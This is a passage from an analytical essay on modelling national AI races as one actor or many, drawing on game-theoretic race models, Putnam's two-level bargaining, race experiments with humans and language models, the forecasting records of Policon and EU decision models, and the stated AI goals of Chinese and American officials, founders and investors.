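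Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose that overruling the company lowers the state's payoff by 0.6 through lawsuits, lost investment and political trouble. The state steps in only when C exceeds 6. A foreign analyst who saw the country race when C was 5 and pause when C was 7 might infer a single actor that bears the full loss from a catastrophe and values racing at 0.9, though nobody in the country values it at more than 0.3. Delay raises the threshold further. If the company has already run half of the risk by the time it obeys, and stopping still forfeits the whole gain, the state steps in only when C exceeds 12.

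The example relies on the company keeping the entire gain. If nine tenths of it went to customers and taxpayers, the company would pause at 2, just like the state. The company and the state act differently because the company's share of the gain differs from its share of the loss, and an analyst would have to estimate both shares.

Beliefs about risk can also make a company more cautious than the state. An official who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would want to race unless C exceeded 30, while a founder who put it at 15% and counted all the harm would want to stop once C reached 2. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, recount that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slower AI development to give safety research time to catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies soon backed him. In a country where company leaders acted on such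 views and officials didn't share them, a model that assumed reckless companies and a prudent state would be wrong about both.

### Races between companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in one country, each dividing its computing power between serving customers, safety work and capability research. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the value of all three, but each lab considers only its own losses. Arriving early also improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

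On Gan's figures, labs without a common rule put half of their computing power into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance. A government that imposed this rule would make its labs behave like a single player. So on these figures, an analyst who assumed a unified country when its labs were free to race would put the risk at 6% instead of 75%.

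These levels are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the labs' sensitivity to arriving first so that they would choose to use half of their computing power for research. The comparisons between cases are more useful. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall to 12%. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the harm that its own research could do, it would fall to 33%. The contest between companies therefore matters more in this model than each company's small share of the loss, which was the whole problem in the split-player example.

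The risk also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, such an accord wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. But the model has no foreign rival, and a government facing one might not want to impose a speed limit.

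Companies left to themselves don't always race. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about profit. Each sees what the other is doing and can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but slower than that maximum. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm is "pacing" when it keeps its AI level with safety knowledge.

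The firms' behavior depends on how high this risk is relative to two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which that profit shrinks with its rival's capability. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the risk rate is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above 1, pacing is stable and perpetual racing isn't. In between, either can happen. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that slows down while the other keeps racing only gives up its lead. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 at *g* = 0.9.

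Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The equations could stay the same, but a firm in this model can lose no more than its future profits, while a state might also count the loss of its citizens' lives. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players took such losses into account. States could therefore show restraint with a technology that firms would race to develop.

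Fudenberg and Koh's finding about information seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues. In the earlier model, with two teams and both μ and *e* at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn each other's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy endangers restraint, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out and responds. The results differ because the teams choose a safety level once while the firms can react to each other, not because of who plays. Comparing two published models therefore rarely shows the effect of the players alone.

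As one remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators track what firms are developing internally. Two American firms could arrange this privately, but an American firm and a Chinese one would probably need the consent of both governments, which would bring states back into the game. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes a voluntary regulator for labs, acknowledges the same dependence on governments. National AI programmes could bypass the regulator, and government pressure or money could lead labs to ignore it.

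### Bargaining abroad and at home

A negotiation over AI limits would involve both countries and companies, which makes it a two-level game. Putnam set out the idea of two-level games in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). He objected to treating even a country's top officials as one actor, because they disagree about the national interest on nearly all important issues. He wrote that "the state" should take a plural verb if it means central decision-makers.

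An invented example shows how bargaining at home affects bargaining abroad. Two governments, A and B, are negotiating a limit on the training of frontier models. On their scale, 0 is a complete halt and 100 is no limit. Each row of the table adds someone who can block the deal.

| Who must accept the deal | Limits they accept | Range left for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Government A | 20 to 70 | 20 to 70 |
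| B's executive | 40 to 90 | 40 to 70 |
| B's legislature | 60 to 90 | 60 to 70 |
| A company in B | 75 or above | None |

An analyst who treats B's executive as the whole country expects a deal between 40 and 70. The two leaders might announce a deal at 55, which B's legislature would then reject. A's officials might conclude that B had negotiated in bad faith, even though its executive had been sincere.

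A strict legislature can help the executive that faces it. If B's executive privately prefers a loose limit, it can truthfully tell A that nothing below 60 would pass. But B has a reason to exaggerate, so A has to decide whether to believe this. If the real minimum is 60 and B insists on 68, A might give way. If A instead holds out for 55 because it thinks B is bluffing, they may lose a deal that both could have accepted.

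The company's row applies only if the company has a real veto, either through allies who can block a law or because it can move its training abroad and make the limit useless. Disliking a limit of 65 doesn't remove the range. B's government could also buy the company's consent with cheap electricity or a government contract. If that lowered the company's minimum from 75 to 65, a deal between 65 and 70 would become possible. All of this assumes that each actor has a stable range, which a legislature with a preference cycle might not have.

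Additional players made agreement easier in Putnam's main case, whereas each one makes it harder in the table. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to extra government stimulus worth 1% of its national output, Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States promised to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. The three governments carried out almost all of these commitments. Putnam argues that a powerful minority in each country already supported its policy but couldn't have prevailed without foreign pressure.

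In Germany, officials in the chancellor's office and the economics ministry wanted a stimulus, while the finance ministry and the central bank opposed it. The chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public and let other countries push him into a policy he privately favoured. American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. The deal would have been hard to predict with a model that treated each of the three countries as one actor, because the majority view in each country was against the policy it adopted.

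Internal division shrinks the range of possible agreements when the additional actors can only block a deal. It can enlarge the range when some of them want what the other country is demanding and can use an agreement to win an argument at home. For AI, an analyst would need to know who could block a treaty, and also whether some officials or companies in each country already want limits but are losing the domestic debate.

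### Role-play and laboratory races

There have been too few real races to advanced AI to test any of these models, so researchers have had people act out races instead. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, some participants play the American and Chinese governments and others play companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024.

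Companies raced each other in most games. They typically stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. American companies argued with American leaders over autonomous weapons, then made deals in return for policies or resources. But the players usually split into two blocs along national lines, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Companies and governments that began as separate players therefore ended up behaving rather like two countries. Cooperation on safety was hard to achieve, and governments usually brought it about, through nationalisation in China or public-private partnerships in the United States.

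This is suggestive, because the designers didn't start with unified countries, but it may show only what the participants expected. Someone playing Baidu who believes that Chinese companies obey Beijing will make Baidu obey Beijing. Participants' expectations may also explain the observation that China was generally more consistent than the United States in its efforts to reduce risk. The evidence is also based on what three senior facilitators remembered when an elicitation expert interviewed them, not on a count of what happened in each game.

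*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a simple controlled experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won a prize, but Unsafe choices raised the winner's risk of a setback that would cancel all of their earnings. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

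The preregistered hypotheses failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, an Unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that a participant would play Unsafe next when the players were level and the participant had just played Safe. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

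Both findings fit the idea that reactions to rivals drive races, as Fudenberg and Koh's model requires. They don't show whether countries react in the same way. Each player in the experiment was one person, who could respond within seconds and had no ministry, board or legislature to persuade. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the shared catastrophe that makes a state and a company want different things in the split-player example. Fernández Domingos and Han also point out that their data can't show that one player's move caused the next.

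Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most models also used a narrow range of strategies. When the researchers sorted all the races into 11 common patterns of play, the human players showed all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

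In versions with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect on how reckless the models were, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case. The description a model received could matter more. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the researchers told it that it was playing a company with a risk-loving executive, it instead took more risks when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

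A legal move doesn't show that a language model has kept track of the race. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better. But even a model that tracked the race perfectly and played exactly like the human participants would still be imitating individuals in a two-player game. To learn about countries from such experiments, researchers would have to put several players with different payoffs on each side and let one of them overrule the others at some loss to itself.

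## Forecasts from models with one actor and with several

Since the 1980s, forecasters have modeled governments as groups of rival actors and compared their predictions with real decisions. The best-known method comes from the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who used it in 1984 to forecast Iranian politics after Ayatollah Khomeini. If modeling a country as several actors improves predictions, these comparisons should show it.

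### Position, capability and salience

An analyst using the method chooses one issue, arranges the possible outcomes along a scale and lists the actors who will try to influence the result. As Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, explains, each actor then gets three numbers. Its position is the outcome it is arguing for, which may differ from the one it privately wants. Its capability is how far it could persuade the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Its salience is the priority it gives to this issue. The simplest forecast is the mean of the positions, weighted by capability times salience:

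Forecast = (c₁s₁x₁ + c₂s₂x₂ + … + cₙsₙxₙ) / (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ)

In this invented example, a country is deciding how freely to import foreign AI chips, on a scale from 0 (no imports) to 100 (no restrictions).

| Actor | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Chipmakers | 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Model developers | 90 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 45 |
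| Local governments | 60 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 9 |
| Total | | | | 1.85 | 72 |

The forecast is 72/1.85, or about 39. A single-actor model in which the planners decide would forecast 20.

Raising an actor's weight moves the forecast towards that actor's position, most strongly when the actor has a large weight and an extreme position. The forecast rises to 50 if the developers' capability doubles to 1.0 and falls to 31 if it halves. Doubling the local governments' capability moves the forecast by less than two points, so an analyst with limited time should focus on the developers.

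The same inputs also give a weighted median, the position with no more than half the total weight on either side. Here it is 20, the planners' position. It would stay at 20 until the developers' weight passed 1.05, and then jump to 60. So if the country settled on 20, an observer couldn't tell whether the planners had dictated the result or had held the median position.

As Achen's result suggests, a single actor with an ideal of 39 would choose the outcome given by the weighted mean. The list of actors is still useful because the analyst can use it to calculate that ideal in advance and revise it when an actor gains power or loses interest.

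Bueno de Mesquita's original forecasting model, which later researchers called the challenge model, uses the same three numbers but adds confrontations between every pair of actors. If actor A challenges actor B's position, B resists with a probability equal to its salience and otherwise gives in. If B resists, A's chance of winning depends on the power of both sides and their supporters. Suppose that the developers would win 40% of the challenges that met resistance. They would then succeed 52% of the time against planners with a salience of 0.8 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) and 70% of the time against local governments with a salience of 0.5. Each actor compares the expected result of a challenge with that of leaving the other alone, and the model predicts who will shift position.

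### The CIA's experience

The CIA used the challenge model under the name Policon. In 1995 and 2002, Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as a political analyst and intelligence officer at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, described the agency's experience with it. His 1995 chapter also covered a second tool, FACTIONS, but the accuracy figures Bueno de Mesquita reports are for Policon.

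CIA specialists on a country or issue supplied Policon's inputs, and Feder compared its forecasts with events and with the specialists' own predictions. By Bueno de Mesquita's account, both were right about the general direction about 90% of the time, but Policon's forecasts hit what Feder called the bull's eye in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the specialists' predictions. In the cases Feder examined where the two disagreed, Policon's forecasts were right. Bueno de Mesquita says the 90% figure is based on more than 1,700 forecasts.

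These results support the method, but they don't isolate the effect of splitting a government into actors. Specialists who used Policon also had to define the possible outcomes and put numbers on their beliefs. Feder, in remarks quoted in *The New Nostradamus*, complained that the agency's ordinary analyses were vague even when they were right. Specialists might have made sharper forecasts if they had only been asked where on the same scale the country would end up, but Feder's comparison didn't include a group that was asked this.

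Analysts did need several actors, though, to forecast whether a government would survive. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) quotes Feder on this use of the models. In a parliamentary system, a forecast far from the prime minister's position meant that the prime minister was vulnerable to defeat, and Feder recalled that analysts foresaw the fall of several governments this way. A single-actor model can't produce that warning because it doesn't represent the prime minister separately from the country's other actors.

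Critics have questioned how impressive the record is. Kesten Green pointed out that the specialists matched the 90% figure. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the difference in precision. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert prediction, objected that a high hit rate means little if the questions are easy or the forecaster raises many false alarms. He added that beating individual experts is unimpressive because averaging their judgements often does so.

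Bueno de Mesquita answered the charge that the questions were easy by giving a sample of those the analysts had studied. They included who would succeed Khomeini, whether China would face serious instability in 1989, and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These were hard questions, but a sample can't show how often the method failed on the rest. The CIA has declassified the questions without saying when its analysts asked them. He also concedes that most of the published assessments don't explain how accuracy was measured. In *Computer Simulations in World Politics*, a public records request, McKelvey asked the CIA for the software, manuals and studies, which could help outsiders check the method's accuracy.

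Academic journals have published hundreds of other forecasts made with these models, many of them before the outcome was known. Anyone can check them, but the researchers chose which issues to study. In one of Bueno de Mesquita's tests, a newer version of the model used data from 1980 to predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year to 2008. Simply assuming no change gave better predictions through the 1980s, but the model did better after that. The test treated each country's government as a single player, because Bueno de Mesquita lacked data on domestic actors, so the later success can't be due to splitting countries up.

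### Seventeen actors in Brussels

*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König, reports a more open test. Researchers interviewed people close to the negotiations about 162 disputed issues in 66 EU legislative proposals. They placed each actor's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. The actors were the 15 member states of the time, the European Commission and the European Parliament. The researchers then ran competing models on the same data and measured how far each forecast was from the outcome.

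The researchers called the weighted mean the compromise model. In the book's closing chapter, *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) report that it predicted best. Models based on the formal rules of voting and proposal did worst, and the challenge model did only slightly better. In a smaller European study from 1994, the challenge model had performed about as well as the compromise model, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to luck.

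Even the most accurate model made large errors. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, draws on Achen's comparison and puts the model's typical error at 17 to 27 points, depending on the procedure. A plain average of the actors' positions, which ignores power and salience, was just as accurate.

Some of this error may come from the scale. If an issue has only two possible outcomes, scored 0 and 100, a forecast of 39 must miss by at least 39 points, even though an analyst could reasonably read it as a prediction of 0. The European data include such issues. An AI policy choice, such as whether to approve a particular chip, might also have only two possible outcomes.

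Bueno de Mesquita later used the same data to test a new model, which gives each actor a fourth number for how firmly it sticks to its position (its resolve). The table shows his mean errors in points when every actor has equal capability. The middle column covers issues on which the EU had no existing policy to fall back on, so bargaining was probably harder. He had resolve data only for a separate set of nine issues, so he gave every actor the same middling value on the others.

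| Forecast | All 162 issues | 37 issues with no fallback | Nine issues with resolve data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge model | 30.2 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
| Weighted median | 28.2 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Weighted mean | 22.5 | 19.4 | 11.8 |
| New model | 22.8 | 16.9 | 8.9 |

On the full set, the new model did no better than a weighted mean simple enough to calculate by hand. It did better on the subsets of 37 and nine issues, which suggests that modelling confrontation helps when actors do confront each other. But the evidence is thin, because the model's inventor chose the subsets and the EU had already made the decisions.

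Schneider and colleagues explain the weighted mean's success by the EU's habit of seeking unanimity even when a majority could legally decide. Governments make concessions to those who care most about an issue and expect the same treatment later. A mean suits that kind of politics because it gives every actor some influence. It suits a country less well if one actor can overrule the others, since the outcome may then depend almost entirely on what that actor will tolerate. The book also covered only completed decisions, so it left out proposals that the Commission withdrew because governments couldn't agree. This may have made bargaining look more consensual than it was.

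### How many actors are enough

The European tests treated each member state as a single actor. France, for example, had one position on each issue, whatever its ministries and companies thought. The tests can show whether splitting the EU into its members and institutions is useful, but not whether splitting France would be.

Results are mixed on whether adding detail about the actors improves forecasts. Schneider and colleagues found that forecasts improved when they added the European Commission and Parliament to the member states. But Golub describes later tests in which Thomson tried four cruder ways of distributing power among the states. One gave every state equal power, and the other three gave all the states' power to a handful of large ones, in one case only France and Germany. In several settings, at least one of the four slightly outperformed a model that used every state's formal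 voting power.

The researchers had also asked their informants which institutions to split into several actors. The informants always said that the Council of Ministers, where the member states meet, had to be split by member state, but that the Commission and the Parliament could each count as one actor. An analyst of China or the United States could likewise model the labs separately but a ministry as one actor, if people who deal with that ministry find that it acts as one.

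### Detail and error

Each additional actor adds at least three numbers that can be wrong. Golub reports that 18 informants rated the relative power of the EU's main institutions from 0 to 100. Their ratings of the Commission under the procedure that gives Parliament a veto ranged from 22 to 100. If specialists disagreed as much about the capability of the model developers in the chip example, their estimates would range from 0.22 to 1.0, and the forecast could be anywhere from 30 to 50.

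Formal rules didn't determine who had power in the EU either. Golub notes that in regression studies, states with more votes did no better than small states at getting what they wanted, and sometimes did worse. Golub used a computer to search for the power scores that best fit the 162 outcomes. The scores differed from formal voting weights and varied widely between procedures, which could reflect real influence or faults in the model or data. An analyst who adjusts the weights after a decision faces the same ambiguity, because weights that fit past decisions may not fit the next one.

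On Bueno de Mesquita's nine issues, the new model's mean error was 8.9 points with the resolve data and 22.2 when he replaced those data with the same middling value for everyone. The weighted mean, which doesn't use resolve, had a mean error of 11.8. The more detailed model was therefore more accurate than the weighted mean only when it had the resolve data, although with nine issues a few large misses could explain much of the difference.

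Bad data can also make a correct model perform worse than a wrong one. Slapin (2014), in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, simulated 150 issues on which one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to another. Slapin then added random errors to the positions and tested whether a researcher would identify the correct model or favour one of cooperative bargaining. The correct model outperformed the bargaining model in 77% of simulations when errors were typically 4 points, but in less than 2% when they were typically 8 points.

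An error in a player's recorded position can change a bargaining model's forecast more than it changes an average of the players' positions. Suppose the existing policy is at 0, the player who must consent wants 25, and the proposer wants 80. The proposer offers 50, which the other player likes exactly as much as the existing policy. If a researcher mistakenly records that player's position as 33, the predicted offer becomes 66, so an error of 8 in the position produces an error of 16 in the forecast. The average of the two players' positions would move by only 4.

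Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) replied in *Testing models of legislative decision making* that Slapin's result depended on an unrealistic assumption about how preferences vary among EU decision-makers. When they simulated more realistic preferences, measurement error was much less of a threat to the earlier conclusions. The dispute matters more for explaining decisions than for predicting them, because a forecaster with noisy inputs may do best with an average even when the real politics works by ultimatum.

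A model can also forecast the outcome correctly but be wrong about which actors changed their positions. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union*, point out that earlier tests compared only final outcomes, although shifts in the actors' positions are central to the models. Someone who wants to influence a country's AI policy may care more about which ministry or company is willing to change its position than about where the outcome falls on a 100-point scale.

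### From Brussels to Beijing

EU researchers could interview officials who had taken part in the negotiations, which analysts of Chinese AI policy usually can't do. The CIA did apply Policon to secretive governments, including to Beijing's policy on Taiwan's role in the Asian Development Bank, but the CIA's record is the hardest for outsiders to check. Neither the CIA's published questions nor the European comparison dealt with AI policy, so they apply to it only by analogy.

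In a direct test, researchers would ask the same specialists for two forecasts before each decision. For the first, the specialists would name the country's goal and predict the choice that best served it. For the second, they would score the separate actors and take the weighted mean. They would have to do this for many decisions, because a single outcome, such as one ruling on chip imports, would be little evidence of which approach was better. In the chip example the two forecasts, 20 and 39, are 19 points apart, which is about how far off the weighted mean typically was in Brussels.

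## What officials, founders and investors say they want

An analyst who models a country as many actors has to know what each one is arguing for to forecast a decision, and usually starts with plans, speeches and interviews. An analyst who models it as one actor uses the same material to identify the country's goal. Both can easily end up comparing officials in one country with founders in another. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), for instance, contrasts Beijing's interest in economic and industrial uses of AI with talk in Washington of a "race to AGI". The contrast is real, but it looks larger if the Chinese evidence comes from government documents and the American evidence from founders' essays. It is fairer to compare the same kind of source in both countries.

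### Three Chinese plans

China's central government announced its ambitions for AI in the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017. The plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also called for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030.

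Much of the plan is about using AI in areas such as farming, courts, hospitals, care for the elderly and defence. One research goal sounds like AGI: human-machine systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But it appears in a long list that also includes quantum computing and polar robots, and it has no deadline of its own. The State Council was more direct about rivalry, calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and saying that China should build a first-mover advantage.

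China's 2017 AI plan left companies to choose which technologies to pursue, while the government would guide, support and regulate them. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) notes that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. An analyst who treats the plan as the start of China's AI effort therefore credits the state with goals that companies adopted first.

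The next major document, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), is mostly about the diffusion of AI across science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Its main numerical target is for the use of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* observes, but it does call for new model architectures, several lines of technical research and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. A lab could use all of these to build either AGI or better factory software, so the absence of the term doesn't show that the plan leaves out the work AGI would need.

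AGI then appeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The mention takes up half a sentence. After encouraging several other kinds of AI, the drafters promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The draft plan mentioned AI in general more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*.

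Readers have drawn different conclusions from those few words. Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed itself to any approach. The forum post suggests that the drafters may not understand how important AGI is. The Chinese term is also ambiguous, since it can mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous than AGI does in English. The mention shows that someone thought the subject worth including. But "explore" sets no date or amount, unlike the adoption targets of 2025, so the plan is weak evidence that AGI has become a national priority.

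The rest of the Five-Year Plan can support several accounts of what China wants. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* emphasises the broad use of AI across the economy. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasises a promise of "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological leadership. The defence publisher Janes points to the army's shift towards "intelligentised" warfare. One government could hold all three aims, or different ministries could each have secured a chapter, and the published text would look much the same either way.

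### Disagreements in Beijing

How China makes its rules sometimes reveals more than the finished documents do. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the lead agency changed over time. The science ministry led after 2017 and stressed development, while provinces and cities offered subsidies and competed to become national AI hubs. Starting in 2020, the internet regulator, whose top priority is controlling information, became dominant. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese leaders gave the main economic planning agency a larger role.

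In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific objections, while large companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final rules, published that July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

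Singer and Sheehan also offer an explanation that fits a single-actor model, which is that Chinese leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. The timing is consistent with this. The crackdown on technology companies continued in 2021, when the economy grew by 8.4%, and rules loosened after growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022 and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind. An analyst who modelled China as one anxious government could therefore have predicted that the 2023 rules would soften, but would have needed to know what the scholars and Baidu were asking for to predict which requirements the regulator would relax.

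The 2025 initiative leaves room for more of this bargaining. The State Council put the economic planning agency in charge of coordination and told regions and departments to adapt the policy to local conditions. It also asked for publicity to build "a broad and cohesive social consensus", which suggests officials didn't think they had one, although such phrases are routine in Chinese policy. An official from the planning agency described the measures as a response to problems companies had raised, in an interview carried by GMT8 Press' *Opinions on Further Implementing the "Artificial Intelligence +" Action* (2025).

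### What Chinese founders and investors want

Some Chinese founders and executives say they are aiming for AGI, a much bolder goal. Liang Wenfeng has called it DeepSeek's destination, and Yang Zhilin has described it as the aim of his company, Moonshot. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, has called it his company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Transformer reports that the head of Zhipu, another model developer, has also stated this aim.

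Brookings describes Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than its American counterpart. They may be exceptions by number of companies, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have more influence on Chinese AI than most of the others. Both companies would have high capability scores in the forecasting models of the previous section. An average that gave every company equal weight would understate how much of the industry's talent and computing power is at companies whose leaders say they want AGI.

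People who say they want AGI don't all mean the same thing by it. American labs mostly expect to reach AGI by training language models with ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, both argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world, Transformer reports. Zhu could count a Chinese robotics programme as AGI research, while an American analyst might see it as evidence that China cares about factories more than AGI.

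Founders also disagree with officials' advisers about timing. According to The Wire China, most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. An adviser with that view could want AGI as much as Liang does and still reasonably prefer factory robots to a giant training cluster.

Investors are the least enthusiastic group about AGI. Zhu Xiaohu of GSR Ventures, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, said in a 2024 interview that he believed in applications that could make money immediately, and dismissed AGI as an investment goal. Liang's complaint about quick money is a founder's description of the same attitude. Officials seem to have noticed it too, since the State Council's 2025 initiative called for more "patient capital", better risk sharing and better ways for investors to sell their stakes. An investor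 who needs to sell within a few years can back a lab that wants AGI only if the lab will have revenue, a buyer or a stock market listing before then.

Stated aims therefore differ more between groups in China than a phrase like "China's AI strategy" suggests. Officials mostly say they want adoption and self-reliance, several leading founders say they want AGI, and investors say they want revenue.

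### American plans and American disagreements

The US government published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a month before China's adoption initiative. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and describes victory as "imperative". According to Transformer, its goal is "global dominance", mainly through the wide adoption of American technology. Its methods include removing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and having federal agencies buy more AI.

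Adoption is central to the main AI plans that the American and Chinese governments published in 2025. The plans differ more in tone and in whose adoption they emphasise. China's numerical targets are for use within China, while American officials stress use of American products abroad. China's government described AI as an international public good and promised to help poorer countries build up their own AI, whereas the American plan opens by describing a race for dominance. That difference is substantial, but much smaller than the one between a Chinese adoption plan and an American founder's essay about superintelligence.

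Successive American governments have also used "winning" for different goals. The table lists the positions that Transformer attributes to officials, companies and an investor.

| Who | What winning means | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration officials | Reaching AGI before China | Limits on chip sales to China |
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | The world running on American technology | Chinese AI systems running on American chips |
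| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Democracies building powerful AI first | Tighter export controls |
| Nvidia | American technology spreading worldwide | Looser export controls |
| OpenAI | American-led AI prevailing over Chinese AI | Data centres, government customers and looser copyright rules |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | The West dominating AI instead of China | Less safety regulation |

The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted America to win, so an analyst who recorded only that goal would miss how their officials differed over AGI. Biden's officials restricted chip sales because they feared that China would build AGI, while Sriram Krishnan, an adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI isn't close, keeping chips from China does less to help America win, and selling them may help American technology spread. Two officials could therefore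 both want the United States to win and still favor opposite export policies.

The heads of the companies also disagree about the goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as writing that his company knows how to build AGI and is beginning to aim for superintelligence. Amodei has predicted something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in a February 2025 interview that a company's declaration that it had reached AGI was meaningless, and that faster economic growth would be a better measure. Jensen Huang of Nvidia talks mostly about industry. At a Washington think tank in December 2025, he described AI as a stack of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. According to the blogger Van Tran (2025), he put the United States generations ahead in chips but warned against assuming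 that China can't manufacture.

Founders and executives in the two countries sound more alike than their governments do. Both countries have labs whose leaders want AGI and companies that mainly want to sell products. Alibaba is pursuing both goals. The two countries differ far more in how much money backs these ambitions.

People who want to win the AI race sometimes also want to slow down. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two conflicting narratives in American debate in June and July 2026. In one, AI is so dangerous that countries must act together to control it, while in the other, China is an adversary that America must outrun. The Project finds it odd that many leading figures believe both, since they lead to conflicting policies.

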